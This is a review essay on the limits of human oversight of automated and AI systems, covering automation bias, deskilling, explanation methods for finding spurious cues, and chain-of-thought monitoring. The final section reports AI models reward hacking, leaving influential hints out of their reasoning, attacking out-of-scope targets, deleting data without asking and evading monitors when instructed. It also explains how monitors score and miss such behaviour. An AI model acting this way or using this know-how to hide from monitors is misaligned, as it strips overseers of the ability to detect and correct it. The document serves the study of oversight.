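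Langer and colleagues apply the same theory to unfair outputs, where the standard of fairness determines what counts as a hit. If a hiring model recommends a man who would do the job better, the recommendation is correct by the standard of job performance, but it may be an error if men and women should have equal chances of selection. Langer and colleagues also sort the influences on sensitivity and the criterion into features of the task, the system and the person. Many of the known limits on human monitoring come from the task, so replacing the overseer may not remove them.

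### Watching for rare faults

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained several of these limits, writing about industrial process plants with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, then leave the operators the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators' remaining job is to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, either take over or call someone more experienced.

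Drawing on Mackworth's studies of vigilance, Bainbridge states that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens on the display. An automatic alarm can watch for rare faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Plants have tried to make operators pay attention by requiring them to keep a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A radiologist who must tick a box for every scan could similarly do so without noticing what the scan shows.

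The half-hour limit may not apply directly to a radiologist, who has a new image to read and a decision to make every few minutes. But the tool's errors are still rare. If she reads one scan every three minutes, a tool that errs on 2% of scans will make an error about once every two and a half hours of reading, and a tool that errs on 0.2% will make one about every 25 hours. Watching a self-driving car is much closer to Bainbridge's case, because the safety driver may have nothing to do for a whole shift.

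Automation can also hide the fault. A control system may compensate for a failing part so well that the operator sees no trend until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". Language models often fail in ways that are not obvious. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate, although a wrong answer can also be fluent and include citations.

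Bainbridge's more serious objection is that monitoring an automatic controller is an impossible task for the operator, however attentive she is. A plant installs the controller because it does the job better than she does, then asks her to check that it is doing the job well. The controller may weigh more factors than she can, and do it faster, so she cannot check each decision as it happens and can at most judge whether the decisions seem acceptable. If the plant automated those decisions because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear why her judgment should prevail when she and the controller disagree.

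Sterz and colleagues see the same irony in parts of AI-based medical diagnosis, but they also cite cases in which operators identified errors by automated systems. The objection is strongest when the overseer has the same information as the system and less skill in using it. A radiologist may know something that the tool lacks, such as that the patient had brain surgery last month. Some faults are also easy for a person to recognise once she looks, such as a scan filed under the wrong patient's name.

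### Complacency and time pressure

Overseers also miss faults because they are busy. Psychologists distinguish automation bias from complacency, in which a person monitors a system too little because she assumes that it is working. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on both in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and explained them as effects of how people allocate attention. Complacency occurs when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one for her attention. For example, a radiologist who also has to dictate reports and answer the phone may neglect a tool that seems to be working.

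Experience offers limited protection. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice or training does not eliminate them. This is a problem for the AI Act, which relies on deployers to appoint competent and trained overseers. A hospital could meet that requirement by appointing its best radiologist, but give her so much other work that she rarely looks at the tool's output.

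Time pressure makes neglect more likely. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article for patient-safety staff, attributes automation bias partly to people's tendency to choose whatever takes the least mental effort, and says this tendency is likely to matter more when they have heavy workloads or little time. Gaube and colleagues add that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. The people who checked the marking of student tests had about 15 seconds per answer, which leaves little time to study an explanation as well.

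Extra checking can also make people worse at their main task. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with a computer's help, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer's decisions added to their workload. An explanation can add to the workload in the same way if the overseer has to read it and still do all her own checking.

### Taking over without knowing the situation

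An overseer who notices a fault also needs to understand the situation well enough to choose the right response. Researchers call this situation awareness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes it as perceiving and understanding the relevant state of one's surroundings, and argues that people lose it as they stop taking an active part and only receive information.

Bainbridge describes how operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They were building up predictions and decisions to use later, which they could not have got from the current instrument readings alone. An operator who has only been monitoring does not have this preparation. If she must take over quickly, she has to act on minimal information when something is probably wrong with the process and the usual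 actions may not work.

Some failures happen too fast for a person to intervene. Bainbridge thought an operator could take over if the process could safely continue for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. With somewhat faster failures, operators might gain time by using emergency responses that simulator practice had made automatic. For failures that unfold within seconds and without warning, she saw no role for human intervention. In her view, the plant needed a reliable automatic response, and if engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For such sudden failures, the fourth probability in the chain is close to zero, and improving the overseer's attention or the explanations she receives will not make up for it.

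AI agents create a similar problem in office work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper with no experiment of its own, cites research that found software developers who let an agent write code become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and then struggle to find and fix even simple faults. They may also approve so many of the agent's requests that they stop reading them closely. Like Bainbridge's operator, they have to judge work without having followed the decisions that led to it.

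### Losing the skill to intervene

Bainbridge also feared that overseers would lose competence through lack of practice. She reported that when an experienced operator changes a setting, the process moves smoothly to its new level, while an inexperienced operator makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who spends years monitoring may become an inexperienced one. Operators' knowledge of the process fades too, since people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on people who had once run them manually, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire those skills. She concluded that the most successful systems, which seldom need a person to intervene, might require the greatest investment in training.

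The best-known evidence of such a loss with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for spotting polyps in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the tool was on or off. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the tool arrived and three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

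Before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 examinations they did without AI (22.4%). The difference is 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. In examinations with AI, the rate was 25.3%. A hospital that compared examinations with and without AI only after the tool arrived would conclude that AI helped, although both rates were lower than before.

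This was an observational study of past records, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The most likely alternative explanation is workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors might have looked less carefully, but the researchers could not check this because they had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. The patients also differed between the two periods. Some measures hardly changed, such as the average number of advanced adenomas per examination (about 0.06 in both periods). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as a possible cause and calls the result an early signal.

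A Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before they had the tool and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with the tool and 36.3% after. Once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before the tool.

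The trial does not rule out a modest loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a noticeable decline. Pedersen and colleagues also point out that the two studies measured different things, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the final phase, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. If AI caused the loss in Poland, that loss may therefore be temporary.

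Reduced attention would explain that better than lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI assistance. The Polish situation is more relevant to oversight because an overseer normally keeps working with the system she is supposed to check. If regular use of the tool makes her search less thoroughly, she will be worst at finding what it misses during the years when the hospital depends on her to find it.

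## How have explanations exposed faults in prediction models?

Developers and domain experts can look for faults in a prediction model as a whole before anyone relies on it, while they have time to test their suspicions. Many of the faults they have found involve a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no valid connection with it, such as a label in the corner of a scan. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss such cues. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that the test data often contain the same cues as the training data, so a model that relies on them still scores well.

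### A pneumonia model that doctors can read

In the mid-1990s, a large research project examined whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, they gave a patient who died a higher risk score than a patient who survived 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method. But another method, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

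The rule that asthma lowered the risk of dying from pneumonia was true of the data, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent these patients home without that care.

The researchers assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it. They still decided not to use the networks on patients, because they could not tell what else might need correcting. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. They chose logistic regression instead, where changing one number could fix the asthma problem.

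Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model, which is readable but more flexible than logistic regression. They used the records of 14,199 patients, with 46 features for each. The model has the form

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

The odds are the probability of death divided by the probability of survival, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Each f is a curve that shows how much a feature adds to or subtracts from the log-odds at each of its values. A doctor can see that the age curve is flat up to 50 and rises quickly after 66. The model also has ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer, which the researchers display as coloured grids.

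Suppose the asthma term is −0.3 (an invented number). It then multiplies the odds of death by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74. For a patient whose risk would otherwise be 10%, the term lowers the odds from 0.111 (1 to 9) to 0.082, which is a risk of 7.6%.

The asthma term in the real model was also negative. A doctor who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous could notice this on the graph and either delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. In the invented example, changing −0.3 to +0.3 would raise the patient's risk from 7.6% to 13.0%. Every curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the model's predictions overall.

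The graphs also revealed problems that the 1990s project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that early or aggressive treatment was again the reason. The heart-rate curve was flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute because the data contained no rates in that range. Whoever compiled the records had apparently entered every normal rate as 0.

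Being readable did not make the additive model less accurate here. It ranked patients correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression and 84.6% for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are hard to read.

A curve shows what the model learned, but not why the data contain the pattern. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, and that the second might be an artefact or might mean that doctors treat the oldest patients differently. A doctor would need to know the cause of each jump before deciding whether to smooth the curve. The asthma term was easier to judge because doctors already knew that its direction was wrong. Experts also cannot carefully examine every term in a very large model. The same team built a model of hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms, and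 they recommend sorting the terms of such models by importance.

### LIME and the wolves in the snow

Most models of images and text are too complicated to write as a sum of readable curves. LIME, the method that produced the plus and minus signs in the hiring experiment, approximates a model near one input. For a photo, it divides the image into patches and makes many copies with different patches blanked out. It runs the model on every copy, then fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's score from which patches are present. Copies that resemble the original more closely count more in the fit. The patches with the largest weights are the explanation. For text, LIME removes words instead of patches. The weights describe the model's behaviour around that input and may be wrong for another.

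Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tested it on a classifier that they had deliberately trained badly. They trained it on 20 photos of wolves and huskies in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it predicted "wolf" whenever a photo had snow or a light background at the bottom. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions, including a husky in snow that it had labelled a wolf and a wolf without snow that it had labelled a husky. The students then saw the same photos with LIME's explanations.

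| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but some of it may have come from looking at the photos a second time, since nobody did so without explanations. The participants also saw only a bad classifier, so the study does not show whether explanations would have reduced trust in a good one as well.

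Another experiment in the same paper did include a better model. Two classifiers sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The first had learned from the original posts, which contained giveaways such as authors' names, and the second from posts with many of these removed. The first was more accurate on the standard test (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on web pages from elsewhere (57.3% against 69.0%). Online workers who saw explanations of both were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world, even though it had scored lower on the standard test.

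### Source tags and X-ray markers

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that he was responding to his questioners' facial expressions, and that researchers now use his name for models that solve a task through an unintended cue.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found such a model among classifiers trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photos. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, a feature attribution method that passes a model's output score backwards through its layers and divides it among the pixels to produce a heatmap. For some horse photos, the heatmap for a neural network highlighted the horse and rider, but the heatmap for an older type of classifier highlighted the lower left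 corner. About a fifth of the horse photos had a tag there naming their source, and nobody had noticed that these tags appeared mainly on horse photos.

The researchers then edited the photos to check what the heatmap suggested. Cutting the tag out of horse photos greatly weakened the older classifier's decision but barely affected the neural network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the older classifier's output changed from "car" to "horse".

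The neural network also had a fault: it relied on the padding that developers add at the edges of photos to make them square when it identified aeroplanes. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed the fault when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye. They found it only after software had grouped similar heatmaps together, and one group of aeroplane photos had heatmaps that highlighted the padding. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed the fault.

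*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examined a more dangerous case, models that several research groups had reported to be accurate at detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The groups took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so a model could classify the images by any consistent difference between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way, using 408 positive images that others had gathered from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative images from an American hospital. The models did well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

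That loss showed that something was wrong, and the explanations helped to identify it. Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources. The researchers also produced counterfactual explanations by training image generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the lungs in medically sensible ways, but often added or removed the side markers too. To confirm that the models used these markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

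Testing on outside data would not have revealed every spurious cue. Patients were positioned differently in positive and negative images in both the American and the Spanish data, so a model could use position and still score well on the Spanish data. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from genuine signs of disease.

### Turning a finding into a repair

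A finding prevents harm only if somebody changes the model, the data or the decision to use them. Developers have several options:

- They can edit a readable model directly, as with the asthma term.
- They can remove the misleading features and retrain. In the experiment with religious posts, online workers with no expertise in machine learning marked words that they thought irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without them. After three rounds, which took each worker under four minutes, the classifiers were much more accurate on outside web pages.
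- They can add a missing feature. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) proposes this for the pneumonia model, which might then learn that asthma itself raises the risk. If the missing feature were intensive care, a hospital would also have to ask for each patient's risk without it, because nobody has yet decided on admission.
- They can penalise a model during training when its attributions give weight to the wrong features. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, cite several papers that do this. The penalty can work only if someone has identified the wrong features and the attributions are faithful.
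- They can clean the data or collect better data. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes software that checks large X-ray collections before training and suggests images for people to review.
- They can withhold the model, as the pneumonia project did with its neural networks.

Correcting a fault in a model can lower its test score if the test data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. For example, correcting the asthma term will reduce measured accuracy if the test patients with asthma also received intensive care. The classifier trained on cleaned posts did worse on the standard test for a similar reason, so a manager who approved changes only when that score rose would have rejected it.

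Most of these options also require access to the training process. A hospital that has bought a finished model may be unable to retrain it. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) notes that existing work has not settled how attributions should guide corrections to a fixed vision model.

### Heatmaps that do not depend on the model

A heatmap can reveal a model's faults only if it would look different for a different model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps change when the model does. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels and did no better than guessing on new images. They argue that if a heatmap stays the same when a model is trained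 on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, it cannot explain anything about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Two methods, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and their heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Many of its scores switched between positive and negative, but a person could still make out the shape of the bird in the photo.

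The researchers also ran an edge detector, which traces outlines without a trained model, and its pictures closely resembled some of the heatmaps. A radiologist might find a heatmap convincing because it traces the anatomy, but such a heatmap would trace the same anatomy for a model that had learned nothing. Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, since a heatmap can change with the model and still be misleading.

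### Testers who see the fault and still hesitate

The 2020 study by Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether heatmaps help to reveal different kinds of fault, and whether people can use them. The researchers trained a classifier on photos in which every bird had a sky background and every dog a bamboo forest. The classifier could then distinguish sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals. The heatmaps correctly highlighted the backgrounds. They were less useful when the researchers had given 10% of the training images the wrong label, because the heatmap for a mislabelled image looked much the same as the one for that image with the right label.

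In the human part of the study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sold animal classifiers. They saw photos of dogs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps from one of three methods, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. With two of the methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for a model that relied on the background. With the third, it was 3 for both models. Most testers of the model that relied on the background said the heatmap did not highlight the part of the image they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

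The testers rejected models with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. This is a poor sign for using heatmaps to detect spurious cues, since models that rely on such cues often make predictions that look right. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely more on heatmaps in a task they know less well than dog breeds. The testers were also judging whole models, which differs from deciding whether to accept a single piece of advice.

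### Cues that the inspector does not expect

The snow, the bamboo and the side markers were visible, and a person could recognise them as irrelevant once a heatmap highlighted them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied cases where the inspector does not know what to look for. They added one of three cues to the training images for one of the model's possible answers: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The models estimated bone age from X-rays of hands, graded X-rays of knees or recognised dog breeds. The researchers counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to the one paired with that cue more than 85% of the time.

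Feature attribution methods highlighted the tag and the stripes when the inspected image contained them. They did not reliably reveal the blur, even to someone who was looking for it. They also did not reveal that a model relied on the tag when the image had no tag, so a heatmap can help an inspector find that fault only if she chooses images that contain the tag.

False alarms were also common. The researchers scored each heatmap on its similarity to an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, with 1 meaning identical. For bone age, the plain gradient's heatmaps scored 0.65 when the model relied on the tag and 0.56 when it did not. For dog breeds, they scored 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one. An inspector who treated a highlighted tag as proof of a fault would have rejected sound models too.

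The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned some participants about possible spurious cues. Participants saw no explanation, a heatmap, the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or a concept score, which measures how much a model's answers depend on something the user has named, such as a tag. The table gives the median ratings, where 5 means "definitely" and 1 means "definitely not".

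| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept score | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the explanations led participants to reject the faulty model without a warning, and that only the concept score did so with one. This seems right, but rejection is a demanding standard. Among participants who had no warning, those shown heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the sound one, while those shown no explanation rated the two the same. Heatmaps and concept scores may therefore have helped people slightly in telling the two models apart, though not enough to keep a faulty model out of use. Showing people influential training images seems only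 to have made them more cautious about both models.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues, and proposes a way to score explanation methods on this. But people can fail to recognise a sign of a fault in an explanation, as they did with the aeroplane heatmaps.

Success with known cues is weak evidence of how often inspection finds unknown ones. Researchers publish the faults they find, but nobody can count the faults that remain in the same models. In experiments with planted cues, the researchers know which images contain the cue, and they usually choose a cue that is easy to see. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from such tests might not transfer to real situations. Auditors of language models face the same difficulty when they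 practise on faults that a colleague has planted.

### Tests on whole datasets

Some recent methods rely less on a person looking at heatmaps one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) criticises that practice for lacking statistical tests. Its method divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by their importance to the model across a dataset, and tests whether the rankings differ between models. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) looks at the training data instead. It planted a patch in the training images of a classifier that had to recognise sheep, then applied Grad-CAM to a test image that the model had got wrong. The heatmap could not show the patch because the test image did not contain it. A method that traces an error back to regions of the training images can find such a cue.

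Developers can also test for a cue without heatmaps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each check X-ray collections for one cue. If a model that responds to image sharpness can separate positive images from negative ones, sharpness is a possible shortcut in that collection. A heatmap would have no particular spot to highlight, because sharpness is a property of the whole image. The study found sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

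For text, *UNMASK* (2026) looks for training examples that contain a suspected cue but have the opposite label. If film reviews that mention a famous director are usually positive, for instance, it looks for negative reviews that mention him. A classifier that labels these positive unusually often is probably relying on his name, and the method then tests this by changing the text. The screening needs such counterexamples, and the COVID-19 collections had none for a marker that appeared only in the positive source.

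*Hide and Seek* (2026) introduces an attribution method and benchmarks it on image models trained with four different amounts of a planted shortcut. The weight that the method gave to real concepts in the images fell along with the models' accuracy on images without the shortcut, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. A drop in this weight could alert an inspector to a problem even if she didn't know what the shortcut was. But the researchers compared models in which they had set the amount of shortcut themselves, and a hospital inspecting one finished model has no such series to compare it with.

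## Can people detect a language model's misbehaviour from its reasoning and internals?

Many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, so overseers can read how a model worked as well as judge the result. They can also study the model's internals, the numbers it computes while it writes. Either might reveal misbehaviour that isn't visible in the answer, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked for a sorting program might write one that only returns the expected answers to the tests.

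### Why written reasoning can inform an overseer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes numbers once through a fixed series of layers, which limits how much it can work out before writing. Once it has written an intermediate result, it can use it in later steps. If a task needs more steps than one pass allows, the model has to write some of them down, where an overseer can read them.

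Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave competition maths problems to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, and did not let it reason in writing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra solved about half of the problems that take people 31 minutes. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved about half of those that take people 3.6 minutes. UK AISI warns that the estimate for Astra may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. If the estimate is roughly right, Astra can do some work without written reasoning that earlier models could do only with it.

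A model's reasoning is most useful when its actions are ambiguous. If a model does badly on a piece of safety research, its actions may not show whether it lacked the ability or did badly on purpose. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by UK AISI, Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the exercise. In a set of runs where such attacks were more likely, Astra always considered in its reasoning which targets were in scope, so a reader would know that it had not simply overlooked the limits. But it also often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and UK AISI could not tell how far this had influenced the attacks.

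Baker and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers monitor models' reasoning for reward hacking, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) notes. This can work only if the reasoning contains some trace of what the model is doing.

### Reasoning that omits what drove the answer

Researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions to test how often a model's chain of thought mentions what influenced its answer. If a model answers B to a question, but answers C when a note suggesting C is added, the note probably changed the answer, and a faithful chain of thought would mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the 2025 results, which covered six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chains of thought mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those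 that mentioned it. When training by reward led models to exploit hints more often, their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the share of these runs in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A model's family and training predicted this share better than its size did. Three automatic methods of classifying the same runs gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little.

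A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are short summaries that omit most of the reasoning. Either way, an overseer who sees only answers will miss most acknowledgments. Some overseers are in that position because providers may show customers only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. In UK AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

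Hint tests may understate how useful a model's written reasoning would be for detecting serious misbehaviour. Copying a suggested answer takes no calculation, so the model need not write about it, but a complicated deception might require written planning. Adding any text to a question also changes some answers by chance, and in those runs the hint had no influence for the model to report.

The steps in a chain of thought can also be wrong when the answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* trained models on grade-school maths using only examples with valid reasoning. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the models' correct answers came with invalid reasoning. Other models, trained on reasoning with some of the words shuffled, were almost as accurate, although none of their reasoning passed verification. The paper does not conclude that the written steps don't matter, and it did not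 measure whether they were faithful. But an overseer who rejected every answer with a faulty step would reject many correct answers on problems like these.

### Monitorability and GPT-6 Astra

An overseer may not need a complete explanation of an answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a monitor can detect a specified behaviour from the reasoning. For example, a chain of thought that gives a false reason for changing a test file could still reveal that the model changed it.

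OpenAI measures monitorability with a set of evaluations that Guan and colleagues introduced in 2025. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The evaluations are of three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
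- Process evaluations use problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property evaluations check whether the monitor can detect something that researchers can measure independently, such as reward hacking on coding tasks that have no honest solution.

OpenAI scores the monitor with a measure called g-mean², which in its basic form is

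g-mean² = hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is how often the monitor flags runs with the behaviour, and the false-alarm rate is how often it flags runs without it. A monitor with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would score 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged every run would score 0.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, used as a monitor, did substantially better when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only actions and final outputs. Scores generally rose with the length of the reasoning. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that unfaithful reasoning was longer, because a long text can leave out one hint and still contain plenty of other evidence.

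OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. For most lengths of reasoning, monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on Sol, and monitors that read both the chain of thought and the actions usually did too. Monitors that saw only the actions scored higher on Astra, though OpenAI attributes some of that gain to monitors misjudging Sol.

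Most of the fall came from shorter chains of thought that left out or weakened the evidence, and Astra more often wrote almost no reasoning. On most tasks the gap narrowed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, but it persisted in a test that used patients' opinions on health questions. The change to the question shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently, so the explanation was plausible but not faithful. On the impossible coding tasks, Astra's reasoning often described a workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol's more explicitly called it a way round the constraint. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

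Astra sometimes evaded its monitors when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide reasoning that a task required. The safety overview stresses that its concerns rest largely on such instructed tests. This is true of the concern about evasion, but the fall in monitorability also appeared when nobody had told Astra to hide anything.

Training pressure on a model's reasoning can make the reasoning less informative, but OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's. It is still investigating why Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the cause is not Astra's use of "looped Transformers", which reuse the same layers for further computation without writing anything. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other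 companies taking this technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all.

OpenAI researchers had warned of such a loss. Gizmodo points out that several of them co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring of reasoning valuable but "fragile". OpenAI now says that similar declines in later models would probably soon make it much less confident that its current monitors can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promises not to accept further decline beyond a limit without new evidence that its models are aligned, but the system card does not specify the limit.

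### Automated monitors and the people they alert

People read only a small part of this reasoning. OpenAI uses language models to monitor all of Astra's work that involves tools, both inside the company and for customers. Inside the company, the system pages people who can stop the work. It also assigns a priority to each problem it detects, and it pages the security team only for problems with the highest priority.

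In a simulation, OpenAI had Astra continue 54,218 coding tasks that OpenAI staff had given to earlier models, and used a monitor to look for misbehaviour. The monitor raised 34 flags for serious cases, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. It flagged minor problems, such as overstated confidence, in 13.6% of tasks, or about 7,400. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each case, the serious ones would take less than six hours and the minor ones about 1,200 hours.

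When people see only what a monitor escalates, their own skill is just one factor in the result:

share of misbehaviour caught = monitor's hit rate × reviewer's hit rate on escalated cases

If a monitor escalates 70% of serious misbehaviour to a human reviewer, and she recognises 90% of what she receives, together they catch 63%. A perfect reviewer would raise this only to 70%. If models become harder to monitor, people can therefore catch less misbehaviour, even if they never read the reasoning themselves.

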